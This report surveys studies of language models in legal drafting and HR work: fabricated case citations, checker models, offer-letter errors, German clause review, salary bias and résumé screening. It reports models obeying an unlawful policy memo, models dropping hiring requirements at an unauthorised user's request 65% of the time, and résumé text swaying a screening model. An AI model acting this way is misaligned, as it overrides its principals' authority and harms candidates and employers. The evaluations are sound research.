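False citations have caused the most trouble in briefs, which can cite dozens of court decisions, whereas a contract may cite only a statute or two. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) takes its figures from a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin. At the start of June 2026, the database listed 1,058 American cases about improper use of AI in a court filing. People without a lawyer made about 60% of those filings, and lawyers made the rest. The database can include only cases in which somebody noticed the misuse and a court reported it.

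A model writes a citation as it writes everything else, by choosing likely text. For a common legal point, the most likely case name and page number often belong to a real decision that appeared many times in the training data. The model is still likely to produce a citation when few or no decisions support the point, because lawyers' arguments nearly always include one there. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers needed authority for pausing a treaty's two-year time limit during an airline's bankruptcy. ChatGPT supplied a nonexistent case, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, with a volume and page number.

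In *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue that part of this behaviour is predictable. They reduce a language model to a single simplified component and assign three numbers to each of four kinds of content: neutral facts, correct law, an unsettled question and falsehood. At each step, the toy model writes the kind of content that best matches a weighted average of everything so far. Given a prompt modelled on *Mata*, it repeats the facts twice, writes six units of correct law and then switches to falsehood.

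The switch depends on the numbers the researchers chose, including starting values of 0.9 for falsehood and 0.8 for correct law. If falsehood started at 0.7 and everything else stayed the same, the toy model would keep writing correct law forever. The calculation shows that a sudden switch is possible but does little to predict when a real model will make one. Even so, a paralegal who checks the first five citations and finds them sound has learned little about whether the sixth is.

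False citations have not declined steadily with newer models. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight successive default models of free ChatGPT and looked up more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as false if no such case existed or if the name belonged to a different case. The false citation rate was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, fell to 1.23% for an early GPT-4o model in mid-2024, and had risen to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones.

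If 6.57% of citations are false and the errors are independent, a brief with 15 citations has a 64% chance of containing at least one false one (1 − 0.9343¹⁵). The errors probably cluster on difficult points, which would lower the chance for an ordinary brief and raise it for one that makes unusual arguments. The study only covers models up to GPT-5.1, so current models may do better or worse.

### Why tools that look up their sources still err

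To reduce fabrication, legal publishers use retrieval-augmented generation, which means searching a database before the model writes. This makes a wholly invented case much less likely, but other errors are still possible. The search may return a decision from the wrong state, miss the one that controls the question, or return one that a higher court has since reversed. The model may also present one side's argument as the court's ruling, or add a sentence that none of the retrieved passages supports.

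In *Hallucination-Free* (2025), Magesh and colleagues tested early retrieval-based products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17% to 33% of queries. Williams cites an earlier study in which general-purpose models answered 58% to 82% of case-law questions incorrectly. The gap is large, but the questions differed, so it doesn't measure exactly how much retrieval helped. Both studies tested tools that are now old.

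A trial by public defenders in New Jersey had worse results. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders*, Stammbach, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents its user supplies. The tool had a small set of relevant briefs to work from, and 66% of its outputs had problems. Some contained invented citations or pointed to the wrong place in the briefs. Others missed the legal context, left things out, or buried the answer in irrelevant text. The 66% covers every kind of problem the defenders found, and the researchers do not break it down by type. The share with false citations is therefore lower if any outputs had only other faults.

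The office chose a more cautious design. Its own tool searches internal guidance and about 2,900 past briefs, and shows the defender the original paragraphs. A model writes only a short summary of each brief to help the defender decide whether to open it. The defender still has to read the source, and the tool gives no ready-made answer that could tempt them to skip it.

The most recent large measurement is Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated in August. Each model works as an agent that can search case law and the web repeatedly before it answers a question on American law. Practising lawyers wrote the questions and listed the points that a correct answer must contain, about nine per question, and a model grades the answers. Claude Opus 5 came first with 90.58% of the available points, but only 55.29% of its answers contained every required point.

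The 45% failure rate is not comparable with the 17% to 33% from older tools, because an answer can fail this test by missing one exception, even if it contains nothing false. The 45% rate is closer to what a supervising lawyer cares about, since a memo that omits the controlling exception can lose a case. The models did worst when they had to reconcile conflicting authorities. Across all the models tested, 20.7% of answers to those questions were complete, compared with 27.3% for questions about whether a rule was still good law and 28.4% overall.

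Lawyers make research errors too. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on 200 research questions. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI products were more accurate. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, whose tools Magesh and colleagues had tested, did not take part, so the study has no newer results for them.

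### One citation in three steps

Suppose the clinics and the software company end up in court, and the clinics' lawyer uses a model to draft a motion asking the judge to penalise the company for bad faith. The draft cites *Chambers v. NASCO, Inc.*, 501 U.S. 32 (1991), and quotes it as recognising "the inherent power to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". A plaintiff in a Colorado case attributed the same words to that decision in a filing that Liu and colleagues use as an example.

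The paralegal first confirms that the case exists by looking up page 32 of volume 501 of the United States Reports, the official series of Supreme Court decisions, and checking that the name and year match, which they do. *Varghese* would fail this check, but a hurried search might not show it. UNC Law Library recounts that when the judge in *Mata* attached a copy of the fake decision to the ruling, both Westlaw and Lexis initially added its full text to their databases, with working links. There is also a real case called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, which has nothing to do with airlines. The paralegal therefore has to open the decision itself rather than rely on a search hit.

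Next the paralegal searches the opinion for the quotation and doesn't find it. The opinion does contain a phrase about a court's inherent power to police itself, so a search for two or three words could produce a reassuring match. The paralegal has to check the whole quotation against the opinion to see that the model made it up. The paralegal then replaces it with the court's actual words and adds their page number.

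The last step is to read the cited passage and decide whether it supports the point and whether the case is still good law. *Chambers* supports the point because the Supreme Court upheld a judge's power to penalise bad-faith conduct. To check whether it is still good law, the paralegal uses a citator, a service such as Shepard's or KeyCite that lists later decisions and how they treated the case. *Chambers* is still good law, but in *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017) the Supreme Court held that an award of legal fees under this power is generally limited to the fees the misconduct caused. The supervising lawyer needs to know about this limit if the motion asks for all of the clinics' fees.

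The hardest false citations to catch are those that fail only at the last step, when someone reads the decision. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a lawyer cited a real Pennsylvania decision, *Blackwell v. Eskin*, for a rule about proving the exact content of a defamatory statement. The name, volume and page were all correct, but the decision contains no such rule. Finding an invented holding like this can take an hour because somebody has to read the case, whereas a fake case takes a minute to expose. Courts have punished lawyers for both kinds of false citation.

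### Using a second model as the checker

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a model can do this checking. They collected 1,300 excerpts, most of them from appeal briefs filed before 2022, and planted false citations in half of the excerpts from briefs. The best system, GPT-5 with access to legal search tools, found 82.8% of the false citations. It reliably caught nonexistent cases and mismatched names. It also caught 82.6% of altered quotations and 84.0% of misrepresented holdings, but only 18.2% of wrong page references, partly because it often could not access the page numbers. It also found real mistakes in briefs lawyers filed before language models were in use.

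Its warnings were much less dependable. The study reports an F1 score of 60.5%, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as F1 = 2PR / (P + R). If the F1 score and the 82.8% recall cover the same citations, precision was about 48%, so roughly half of the warnings were false alarms. That proportion would be higher in a real brief with a smaller share of false citations than the test.

For the clinics' paralegal, such a checker is worth running. It takes little time and may catch something the paralegal overlooked, and a person has to confirm each warning anyway. But a lack of warnings is weaker evidence that a draft is sound than it seems, because two models trained on much the same text may both miss the same invented case or missing exception.

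The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose the model that wrote the draft reviews its own work, a second model reviews it again, and each misses 35% of the errors, about the rate of the best model on ContractScrub. If m is the share each one misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two models each miss 35% of the errors in a draft and their misses are uncorrelated, 12% of the errors get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 24% do. If both models miss exactly the same errors, 35% get through and the second review adds nothing. None of the tests described here measured this correlation for legal work, so users can't tell from published figures how much safer a second model makes them. Choosing a model from a different developer may reduce the overlap, but developers train on much of the same public text.

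Giving the checker different information probably matters more than choosing a different checker. A model that sees only the draft can judge whether a citation looks right, but the first model was already good at producing citations that look right. Chen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when designing the automatic grading for their model's training. Because a grader without access to documents "cannot reliably verify correctness", they had it grade the quality of the reasoning and checked the facts separately against the cited sources. They tested whether a citation exists with a database lookup, which doesn't rely on a model's judgment.

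A law firm can divide the work in the same way. Ordinary software can confirm that a case exists and that a quotation matches the text. The firm can then give the second model the full decision and ask it a narrow question, such as which passage, if any, supports the sentence in the brief. If the model identifies a passage, the paralegal can read it in a minute or two. If it finds none, somebody has to read the decision, and the reliability of that kind of human checking has been studied separately.

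## Preparing an offer letter or employment contract

An HR staff member can usually check an offer letter against the approved terms in a few minutes. An error that gets through can still do a lot of harm, because many candidates resign from another job once the letter arrives.

### What an American offer letter has to get right

No researchers seem to have counted the errors models make in American offer letters, so this table lists likely errors rather than measured ones. They follow the pattern of the contract tests, in which models invented details, left out conditions and used common wording where it did not fit.

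| Term | Likely error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Finance manager" for a bookkeeper | The employee can cite the letter when claiming a manager's duties or pay |
| Pay and pay period | The twice-monthly sum, payable every two weeks | The employer promises two extra payments a year |
| Overtime status | "Exempt", because the job has a salary | The employer may owe unpaid overtime |
| Start date | A date before the background check can finish | The candidate leaves the old job before the new one is certain |
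| Conditions | No mention of references or a background check | The offer is unconditional |
| At-will wording (either side may end the job at any time) | "Permanent position" or "guaranteed first year" | The employee can argue that the employer needs a good reason to dismiss |
| Benefits | Health insurance from the first day, when the plan has a 60-day wait | The insurer follows the plan, and the employer may have to cover the gap |
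| Later work | A one-year ban on joining a competitor | The ban is void in California and several other states, and the employee may have a claim |

At $62,000 a year, the furniture maker's bookkeeper would get $2,583.33 twice a month. If the letter sets that payment for every two weeks, the bookkeeper would get 26 payments a year instead of 24, for a total of about $67,167. People also confuse totals and instalments when no model is involved. In a case before the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts, a company had signed a severance agreement for $680,000 a month over sixteen months. The company said it had meant $680,000 in total, or $42,500 a month, and the former employee claimed at least $11 million.

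Salaried employees can be entitled to overtime, though many people assume that anyone with a salary is exempt. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the main federal wage law, most employees earn one and a half times their normal rate for hours beyond 40 a week. The usual exemptions for office staff depend on both duties and salary. California sets its own minimum salary for these exemptions, $70,304 in 2026, so a bookkeeper on $62,000 does not qualify there. If the bookkeeper works 45 hours a week for 50 weeks, the furniture maker owes about $11,200 in overtime, before any penalties.

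An overtime clause can be unlawful and still look like ordinary HR language. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a test built on planted contract errors, gives the example of replacing a promise of overtime pay with "may receive overtime compensation as determined by management". The new wording breaches federal law because overtime pay is not at management's discretion. Changing "will comply with all applicable employment laws" to "shall make reasonable efforts to comply" weakens the promise without clearly breaking any law, and the test does not count it as a violation.

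Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer that orders a background report from an outside agency must first tell the candidate in a separate document and get written permission. If a model puts the notice and the permission into the offer letter, the paragraph may look complete but won't satisfy the statute. At-will wording also has to fit state law. Montana, for example, generally requires good cause for a dismissal after the probationary period, even if the letter describes the job as at-will.

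### Written particulars in England and clause control in Germany

An American offer letter would omit much of what English law requires, even with the salary converted to pounds. The Employment Rights Act 1996 requires employers to give each new employee a written statement of particulars by the first day of work. It must cover, among other things, the amount and frequency of pay, hours, holiday, sick pay, notice and any probationary period. At-will wording doesn't work either, because the employer must give at least a week's notice after a month of employment. Omissions are therefore the main danger in a generated English letter, and a checklist taken from the statute will catch most of them.

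In Germany, the harder problem is terms the employer should not have included. German courts review an employer's standard terms for fairness under the Civil Code, even if the employee signed them. If a clause is unfair, the court normally strikes it out and applies the general law instead of narrowing it to what would have been allowed. An employer that asks for too much can therefore end up worse off than if it had written a modest clause.

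Courts continue to invalidate employment contract clauses. In *German court strikes down blanket garden leave clauses in contracts*, Gilbert (2026) reports that the Federal Labour Court rejected a standard clause allowing the employer to send an employee home on paid leave at will. A month earlier, in *Staff cannot contractually waive remuneration right, German court rules*, Stephens (2026) reported a ruling against clauses that free employers from back pay in disputes over wrongful dismissal. A draft from a model trained before these rulings will not reflect them unless the model searches for current law, and neither will an old template.

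### The Munich tests of German employment contracts

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) have measured how well models recognise unfair or void clauses in employment contracts. Wardas and Matthes (2025), in *AI-assisted German Employment Contract Review*, published a dataset of clauses from German employment contracts, each labelled valid, unfair or void. The law firm Sylvenstein annotated the contracts, according to TUM's *AI-Assisted Legal Analysis and Correction of German Employment Contracts*.

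In *LLMs for Legal Subsumption in German Employment Contracts* (2025), the same two researchers removed duplicate clauses, which left 891, 112 of them void. They tested models with no legal sources, with the full text of the relevant laws and rulings, and with 24 short guidelines written by two lawyers. Under one guideline, a standard term that forbids employees to assign their wage claims to someone else is void. The guidelines average 27 words, while the rulings average more than 3,700.

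| Model and sources | Share of void clauses found | Share of "void" warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no sources | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-4o, full laws and rulings | 37% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, lawyers' guidelines | 80% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no sources | 91% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1, lawyers' guidelines | 98% | 51% |

DeepSeek-R1 found 91% of the void clauses, or about 102 of them, but only 19% of its warnings were correct. It must therefore have labelled some 536 clauses void, or six in ten of the whole set.

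The guidelines helped a great deal, but the test overstated how well they would work in practice. The lawyers wrote them by grouping the void clauses in the same dataset, so every void clause had a guideline that fitted it. If a firm wrote its own guidelines, some void clauses in new contracts would match none of them. The full-text test was also easier than real work, because the researchers gave the models the right laws and rulings for each void clause instead of making them search.

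*LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) tested whether models could repair unlawful clauses as well as find them. It extended the dataset and compared GPT-4.1, an older non-reasoning model, with four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek V3.2. A good repair had to make the clause lawful and change its meaning as little as possible.

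The reasoning models repaired clauses better than GPT-4.1 but were less precise at identifying the invalid ones. Among them, GPT-5 rewrote far more of each clause than Claude Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek V3.2 did, with about the same legal result. Unneeded rewriting is a problem in an employment contract because HR has to check whether the new wording has accidentally changed a benefit.

A companion paper, *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* (Wardas, 2026), helps explain the weaker detection. It found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro became less accurate as they reasoned more, because they read ambiguous legal terms too critically. GPT-4.1 had the best F1 score, averaged over the three labels, but at 0.60 it was still far from reliable.

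Wardas recommends using separate models for finding and repairing clauses. All the models in these studies are more than a year old, so their ranking may have changed. Separating the tasks still makes sense, because even a good repair to an already valid clause is wasted work and may take away a right the employer was entitled to keep.

Results from China also suggest that training on local law helps. In the *Chinese Labor Law Large Language Model Benchmark* (2026), the developers' own specialised model scored 0.68 and the best general model scored 0.61. But earlier legal models scored about 0.29, so a product labelled as legal may still perform worse than a general model.

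### When company policy conflicts with the law

HR staff usually add a manager's memo or company policy to the request they give a model, and some of those instructions may be unlawful. Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026), in *HireWatch*, tested this with a different HR document, the list of questions for a job interview. They told 18 models to choose 25 questions from a bank of 200, of which 50 were unlawful under federal law. Nine licensed attorneys audited the bank.

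Given only the job title and details of the work, no model made unlawful choices more than 6.6% of the time. Nghiem and colleagues then added memos, such as an internal policy requiring interviewers to assess certain personal matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro made no unlawful choices with the job duties alone, but with the policy memo 63.4% of its choices were unlawful, or about 16 of the 25 questions. Picking at random would give 25%, so the model was following the memo. The researchers had switched off its reasoning for this test, which may have made the result worse.

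The same memo also raised HR professionals' share of unlawful choices, from 1.2% to 11.6%. Nine of the 18 models did worse, while some newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.7, barely changed.

A short instruction naming the relevant laws lowered the HR professionals' rate to 1.9% and helped most models almost as much. Pasting in the legal text itself added little. But in the German tests, legal guidelines made a large difference. This is probably because the models had already learned the well-publicised American rules on interview questions and only had to be prompted to apply them, but had learned much less about German standard terms.

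Someone should therefore check the company's instructions for offer letters before giving them to a model. If the policy requires a non-compete in every letter, a model may well put one in the California letters too.

### Pay and wording that change with the candidate

A different risk arises when a manager asks the model what to pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, keeping the work history, education and skills identical. Five models, prompted to act as either a recruiter or a senior HR expert, estimated a salary for each version.

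Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles. The gap ranged from 0.98% to 2.82%, or about $1,300 to $3,800 a year on a $135,000 salary. The models were mostly old or small, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

Besides the name and pronouns, the versions differed in wording. The male ones used terms such as "decisive" and "technical lead", and the female ones "empathetic" and "people manager". Keita and colleagues therefore swapped the wording on 300 résumés. The male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role they tested, while the male name and pronouns alone clearly raised it in four. Where the effect of the name and pronouns was detectable, it accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. Some of the rest may reflect a real difference between the jobs that "technical lead" and "people manager" describe.

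The models also wrote short recommendations, which described the female versions in warmer terms and the male versions in more assertive ones. Most of that difference came from the models repeating words already in the résumé. A manager who describes two equally good candidates differently can therefore expect the model's text to differ in the same way.

Earlier models showed a similar bias in pay. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026), which is based on a 2024 thesis, compared the total pay that seven models offered women and men. Most offered women less, but GPT-4 and Gemini did not. Telling the models to be fair and unbiased did not reliably remove the gap.

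Candidates who ask a model for advice may also get biased figures. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) tested four models with 80,000 queries about candidates who differed only in first name and pronouns. All four recommended higher salary targets for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average gap, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The models also ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men, although none of the candidates had mentioned children or any preference.

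Born and colleagues studied advice to candidates, but employers could run into the same problem. If HR asks a model to personalise offer letters, one new hire's letter might emphasise flexible hours and another's equity. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, but employers have little to gain from the variation. Under the federal Equal Pay Act, a worker who gets less for equal work because of sex can win without proving that the employer intended to discriminate.

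Removing the name may not be enough to prevent bias. According to *It's How You Ask* (2026), writing habits more common among women, such as hedging with "I think", influenced models more than names did. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) reports that models recommended lower starting salaries for non-White users than for White users with the same qualifications. A model can do this even if it gives everyone equal answers on other tasks. Keita and colleagues cite a comparison of three tasks in which bias was negligible in answers to benchmark questions and greatest in advice on salary negotiation.

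The simplest protection is to decide the pay before using the model. The employer can set a range for the job, choose a figure for reasons it can write down, and give the model that figure to copy. The model can write the letter without the candidate's résumé or emails.

### A letter for $153,000 instead of $135,000

Suppose HR approves a salary of $135,000 a year for an analyst, but the offer letter sent to the candidate lists $153,000. The digits may have been transposed in the instructions or in the draft. The candidate signs, then resigns from a job that pays $128,000, and HR notices the error a week later.

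By signing, the candidate accepted the offer as a reasonable person would read it. HR's unstated intention counts only if the candidate knew or had reason to know it. If the advert gave a range of $130,000 to $160,000 and nobody discussed a figure, a letter offering $153,000 looks genuine. If the recruiter had said $135,000 on the phone, the candidate had good reason to ask about the difference.

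Legal-Island's *The Partners of Haxby Practice v Collen* describes an English case in which an employer offered a salary of £22,427 by telephone and then sent a letter giving £30,762, 37% more. The new employee asked about the start date but did not mention the salary.

American courts often turn to the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the American Law Institute's summary of contract law. Section 153 covers a unilateral mistake, one made by only one party. The employer can cancel the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, had a material effect on the exchange and was not a risk the employer bore. It must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable or that the candidate had reason to know of the mistake or caused it.

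An extra $18,000 a year is material, but it is hardly unconscionable when the employer can end the job at any time. The result depends mostly on whether the candidate had reason to know of the error. A lawyer in HCAMag's *Ask a lawyer* gives a tenfold salary as an example of an error serious enough to make a contract unenforceable, but a candidate could much more easily believe a salary 13% above the intended figure.

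The employer may also have borne the risk. Under section 154 of the American Law Institute's *American Restatement 2nd of the Law of Contracts*, a party bears the risk if it knew that it had only limited knowledge of the relevant facts but treated that knowledge as sufficient. A candidate's lawyer could argue that this describes an employer who sends a model's draft without reading it. The employer would answer that it knew the right salary and made a slip in writing it down. Ordinary carelessness doesn't usually rule out relief, so the employer probably has the better argument if somebody checked the letter.

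Cancelling the contract would leave the employer without an analyst. To keep the contract but change the figure, the employer needs reformation, in which a court corrects the document to match what the parties had agreed. In a Michigan case, an HR director entered a total severance payment of $80,805.97 as the weekly amount for 34 weeks, which came to about $2.7 million. The trial court corrected the agreement (National Law Review, 2025). The agreement referred to guidelines that gave the right basis for the payment, and Burns notes in *Employer Gets Relief from Separation Agreement Typo* that the employee had kept quiet about the error and tried to profit from it.

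The analyst's employer has a weaker case if the two sides never discussed $135,000, because an internal approval is not an agreement with the candidate. The standard of proof is also high. In a decision published by the Delaware Courts, a judge refused to rewrite an employment agreement to guarantee an employee's stock options because the employee had not proved the earlier understanding by clear and convincing evidence. Winning can also be slow. *Hong Kong court confirms that a party cannot enforce a contract* (Leung and Kong, 2021) describes an employer that escaped a mistyped settlement sum only after a decade-long lawsuit.

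The employer usually has a cheaper option. Because the job is at will, it can tell the analyst that pay will be $135,000 from a future date, and the analyst can stay or leave. The new rate cannot apply to work already done, so if HR had noticed only after two months, the analyst would normally keep the extra $3,000 earned by then. Some states require written notice before a pay cut, and a promise such as "guaranteed for the first year" would prevent the employer from making one during that period. English and German employers generally need the employee's consent to cut pay, so the same typing error can last much longer there.

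The most expensive response would be to withdraw the offer. Under section 90 of the *Restatement*, a court can enforce a promise if the employer should have expected the candidate to act on it, the candidate did so, and injustice would otherwise follow. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a pharmacist resigned and turned down another job after receiving an offer. The employer then failed to get a favourable reference and hired someone else. The Minnesota Supreme Court allowed the pharmacist to recover what he had lost by leaving the old job and refusing the other one. If the analyst needed four months to find work at the old pay, that loss would be about $42,700. Courts in some states reject such claims because an at-will employer could have dismissed the candidate on the first day.

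If the employer keeps the offer open at $135,000, the candidate has to show that the wrong figure caused a loss. Someone who would have left a $128,000 job for $135,000 anyway has lost little. The claim is stronger if the old employer offered $145,000 to stay and the candidate refused because of the letter.

A deliberately misleading job offer can be fraud, though an honest typing error is not. In *Lazar v. Superior Court* (1996), the California Supreme Court allowed a fraud claim by a man who moved from New York to Los Angeles for a job after the employer made false promises about its security and pay. There seems to be no reported decision yet about an offer letter drafted by a model. The rules on mistake and reliance concern what the employer communicated and what the candidate reasonably believed, so a court would have little reason to treat a model's typing error differently from a clerk's.

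### Letters that software sends unread

Some HR systems can send an offer letter as soon as a manager marks a candidate as hired. An employer can't escape a contract merely because no person looked at the letter. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without review by an individual. Under section 14, such a program can form a contract with a person or another program, even if nobody on the employer's side knew about it. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the official comments extend this to the acts of the person's electronic agent.

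The federal E-SIGN Act, which also covers New York, has a similar rule. A contract does not lose its effect just because an electronic agent helped to form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. The employer could dispute attribution if an outsider had broken into its system, but would have a much harder time doing so if it had set up the system to send offers and the model had inserted the wrong number. The uniform act's drafters wrote in 1999 that programs might one day act autonomously, and they left courts room to apply the act to such programs.

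The act's special rule on errors mostly helps the candidate. Under section 10, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent can undo it if the software gave no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. An employer whose software makes the mistake must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

A letter about pay can bind an employer even if its sender has no power to set pay. In the English case *Mr David Hershaw and Others v Sheffield City Council*, staff received a letter that put them on a higher grade than the council said it had decided on. The first judge held that the letter had no contractual effect because its writer had no authority over pay. The Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed because the writer had authority to tell staff what the council had decided. It sent the question of mistake back to a new tribunal. Software that an employer uses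 to announce its hiring decisions is in much the same position as that writer.

A message can bind an employer without looking like a formal contract. HCAMag's *'A very common mistake'* reports on *Adams v. Thinkific Labs*, in which a Canadian employer emailed a bare offer with no termination clause and the candidate accepted it. The Supreme Court of British Columbia ruled for the employee. An automated message with the title, salary and start date could commit an employer in the same way before the full contract is ready.

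### Letters that need no model

Many employment letters don't need a language model. A fixed template with blanks is enough for a standard offer to an hourly or salaried worker in one state, if HR has already approved every term. It is also enough for letters that confirm a start date, a routine raise or a person's employment. An employer with staff in several states can keep a template for each state and have a lawyer review each one once a year and after any relevant change in the law.

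Ordinary software can fill the blanks from the approval record and refuse to send a letter that fails a few simple tests:

- The salary equals the approved figure and falls within the range for the job.
- The payment per period, multiplied by the number of periods, gives the annual salary, apart from rounding.
- The work location matches the state of the template.
- A named person has approved the overtime status and the conditions.

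With $135,000 in the approval record, the first test would have stopped the $153,000 letter. It would have missed the error if somebody had typed $153,000 into the record, so a second person should confirm the salary entered there.

A template is not enough when an offer has terms specific to it, such as equity, a negotiated severance payment, work from another country or a restriction on later employment. A model can help write a first draft of those terms. The salary should still come directly from the approval record, and an employment lawyer should read the new wording before HR sends the document.

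## Setting up a résumé screen and testing whether it finds the better candidate

HR staff can check an offer letter against the salary they approved, but they can't check a résumé screen this way because nobody knows in advance which applicant would do the job best. The employer can still write down what it is looking for and test the screen's validity, the degree to which it favors better-qualified applicants and ignores what is irrelevant to the job.

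### Turning the job into qualifications

The furniture maker in California asked a model for the best eight of ninety applicants without defining "best". A usable instruction starts with a list of required qualifications, without which an applicant can't do the job, and a list of preferred ones, which count in an applicant's favour. For the bookkeeper, the owner might require two years of bookkeeping, experience of running payroll and knowledge of the firm's accounting software. The owner might prefer applicants who also have experience with stock records or California sales tax.

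Each item on the list should be something a résumé can show, which rules out "passion for numbers". If "a degree or equivalent experience" is acceptable, the list should define "equivalent". The owner also has to decide what happens when a résumé doesn't mention a required item. Some bookkeepers run payroll every month but leave it off their résumés, so a one-line email asking about it may be fairer than a rejection.

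Without such rules, the model applies its own weights. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) measured this in *Can AI Judge You?* with 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, in fields from software to medicine. For each job, they used a model to write a résumé with all the required qualifications, then made 14 variants by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Four models judged each résumé 20 times. For a software job that required both database skills and automated testing, removing the evidence of database skills lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by about 20 points out of 100, while removing the evidence of testing lowered it by about 4. Removing the testing evidence raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 2 points.

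### Six forms of judgment

The employer next chooses what the model should return. Roy and colleagues tested six forms.

| Form | What the model returns | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Shortlist or reject | It is simple and needs no cut-off |
| Grade | A category from 1 to 5 | The employer can describe each grade in words |
| Score | A number from 0 to 100 | It registers small differences |
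| Checklist | Present, absent or unclear for each qualification | A person can check every entry against the résumé |
| Comparison | The stronger of two candidates, or a tie | It needs no scale |
| Ranking | An order for a group, here of four | It produces a shortlist directly |

Scores responded most reliably to changes in the résumé. When one required qualification was missing, the average score fell in 11 to 14 of the 14 jobs, depending on the model. The share of "yes" answers fell in ten jobs for GPT-OSS-120B and in none for Nemotron-3-Ultra. Even when three required qualifications were missing, Nemotron-3-Ultra's share of "yes" answers fell in only two jobs.

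On the checklist, all four models reliably noticed added qualifications. They were much less consistent at noticing missing qualifications, with detection rates from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But mistakes in a checklist are easier to correct than mistakes in a score, because the employer can have the model quote the résumé line that supports each "present" and use ordinary software to confirm that the line exists.

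Comparisons and rankings depended heavily on the order of the résumés. All four models picked the stronger candidate more often when that candidate's résumé came second. Roy and colleagues reported a difference of 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Both models picked the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate's résumé came first. In groups of four, the strongest candidate did best when their résumé came last.

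An employer can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie. With ninety applicants, comparing all 4,005 pairs this way takes 8,010 comparisons, while scoring takes only ninety judgments. For the bookkeeping job, it would be sensible to use a checklist for the required qualifications and a score to rank the applicants who have them all. The owner can verify the checklist, and the less transparent score affects only the choice among qualified people.

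### A cut-off for one model applied to another

An employer that screens résumés by score has to set a cut-off. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the cut-off at which its scores best matched its own yes-or-no answers. This was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two models. They measured the match by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of "yes" answers at or above the cut-off and the share of "no" answers below it. At these cut-offs, balanced accuracy ranged from 78.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 98.7% for Nemotron-3-Ultra.

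Suppose an employer sets a cut-off of 73 using DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then switches to MiniMax-M3 without changing it. The table shows the results of applying three cut-offs to MiniMax-M3's average scores for the software job.

| Candidate | Average score | Cut-off 53 | Cut-off 66 | Cut-off 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has every required qualification | 72.0 | Pass | Pass | Reject |
| Same, with three required qualifications removed | 59.5 | Pass | Reject | Reject |
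| Same as the first, with three preferred qualifications added | 81.2 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The old cut-off of 73 rejects a candidate who meets every requirement. MiniMax-M3's own cut-off of 53 passes one who lacks database skills, automated testing and experience connecting software systems, all of which the job requires. The model shortlisted all three versions every time it gave a yes-or-no answer, so a cut-off chosen to match those answers also passes the unqualified candidate.

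A cut-off of 66 gives the right results here, but the employer can find it only by knowing which candidates are qualified. The employer therefore has to set the cut-off using résumés that people have already assessed. It should do this separately for each job, and again whenever the vendor changes the model.

### Exceptions and records

Sometimes an employer has a good reason to waive a requirement. The furniture maker might accept a bookkeeper who has never run payroll but has done the rest of the job for ten years. In a larger company, a recruiter might assess applicants but only a named HR manager can grant exceptions. Roy and colleagues gave models a hiring rule without saying who could change it, then had an unauthorised user ask the models to drop a requirement and shortlist the candidate. The models complied 65% of the time. Stating who had permission reduced this to 6%, but the software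 around the model should still check the user's identity and block unauthorised changes. Text in a résumé can also sway a model, and separating that text from the instructions reduces the effect.

Exceptions can lower the quality of hiring even when the right person grants them. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that when managers overrode a job test's recommendations, the people they hired tended to leave sooner. An employer that records its exceptions can check whether the people it hires that way also leave sooner.

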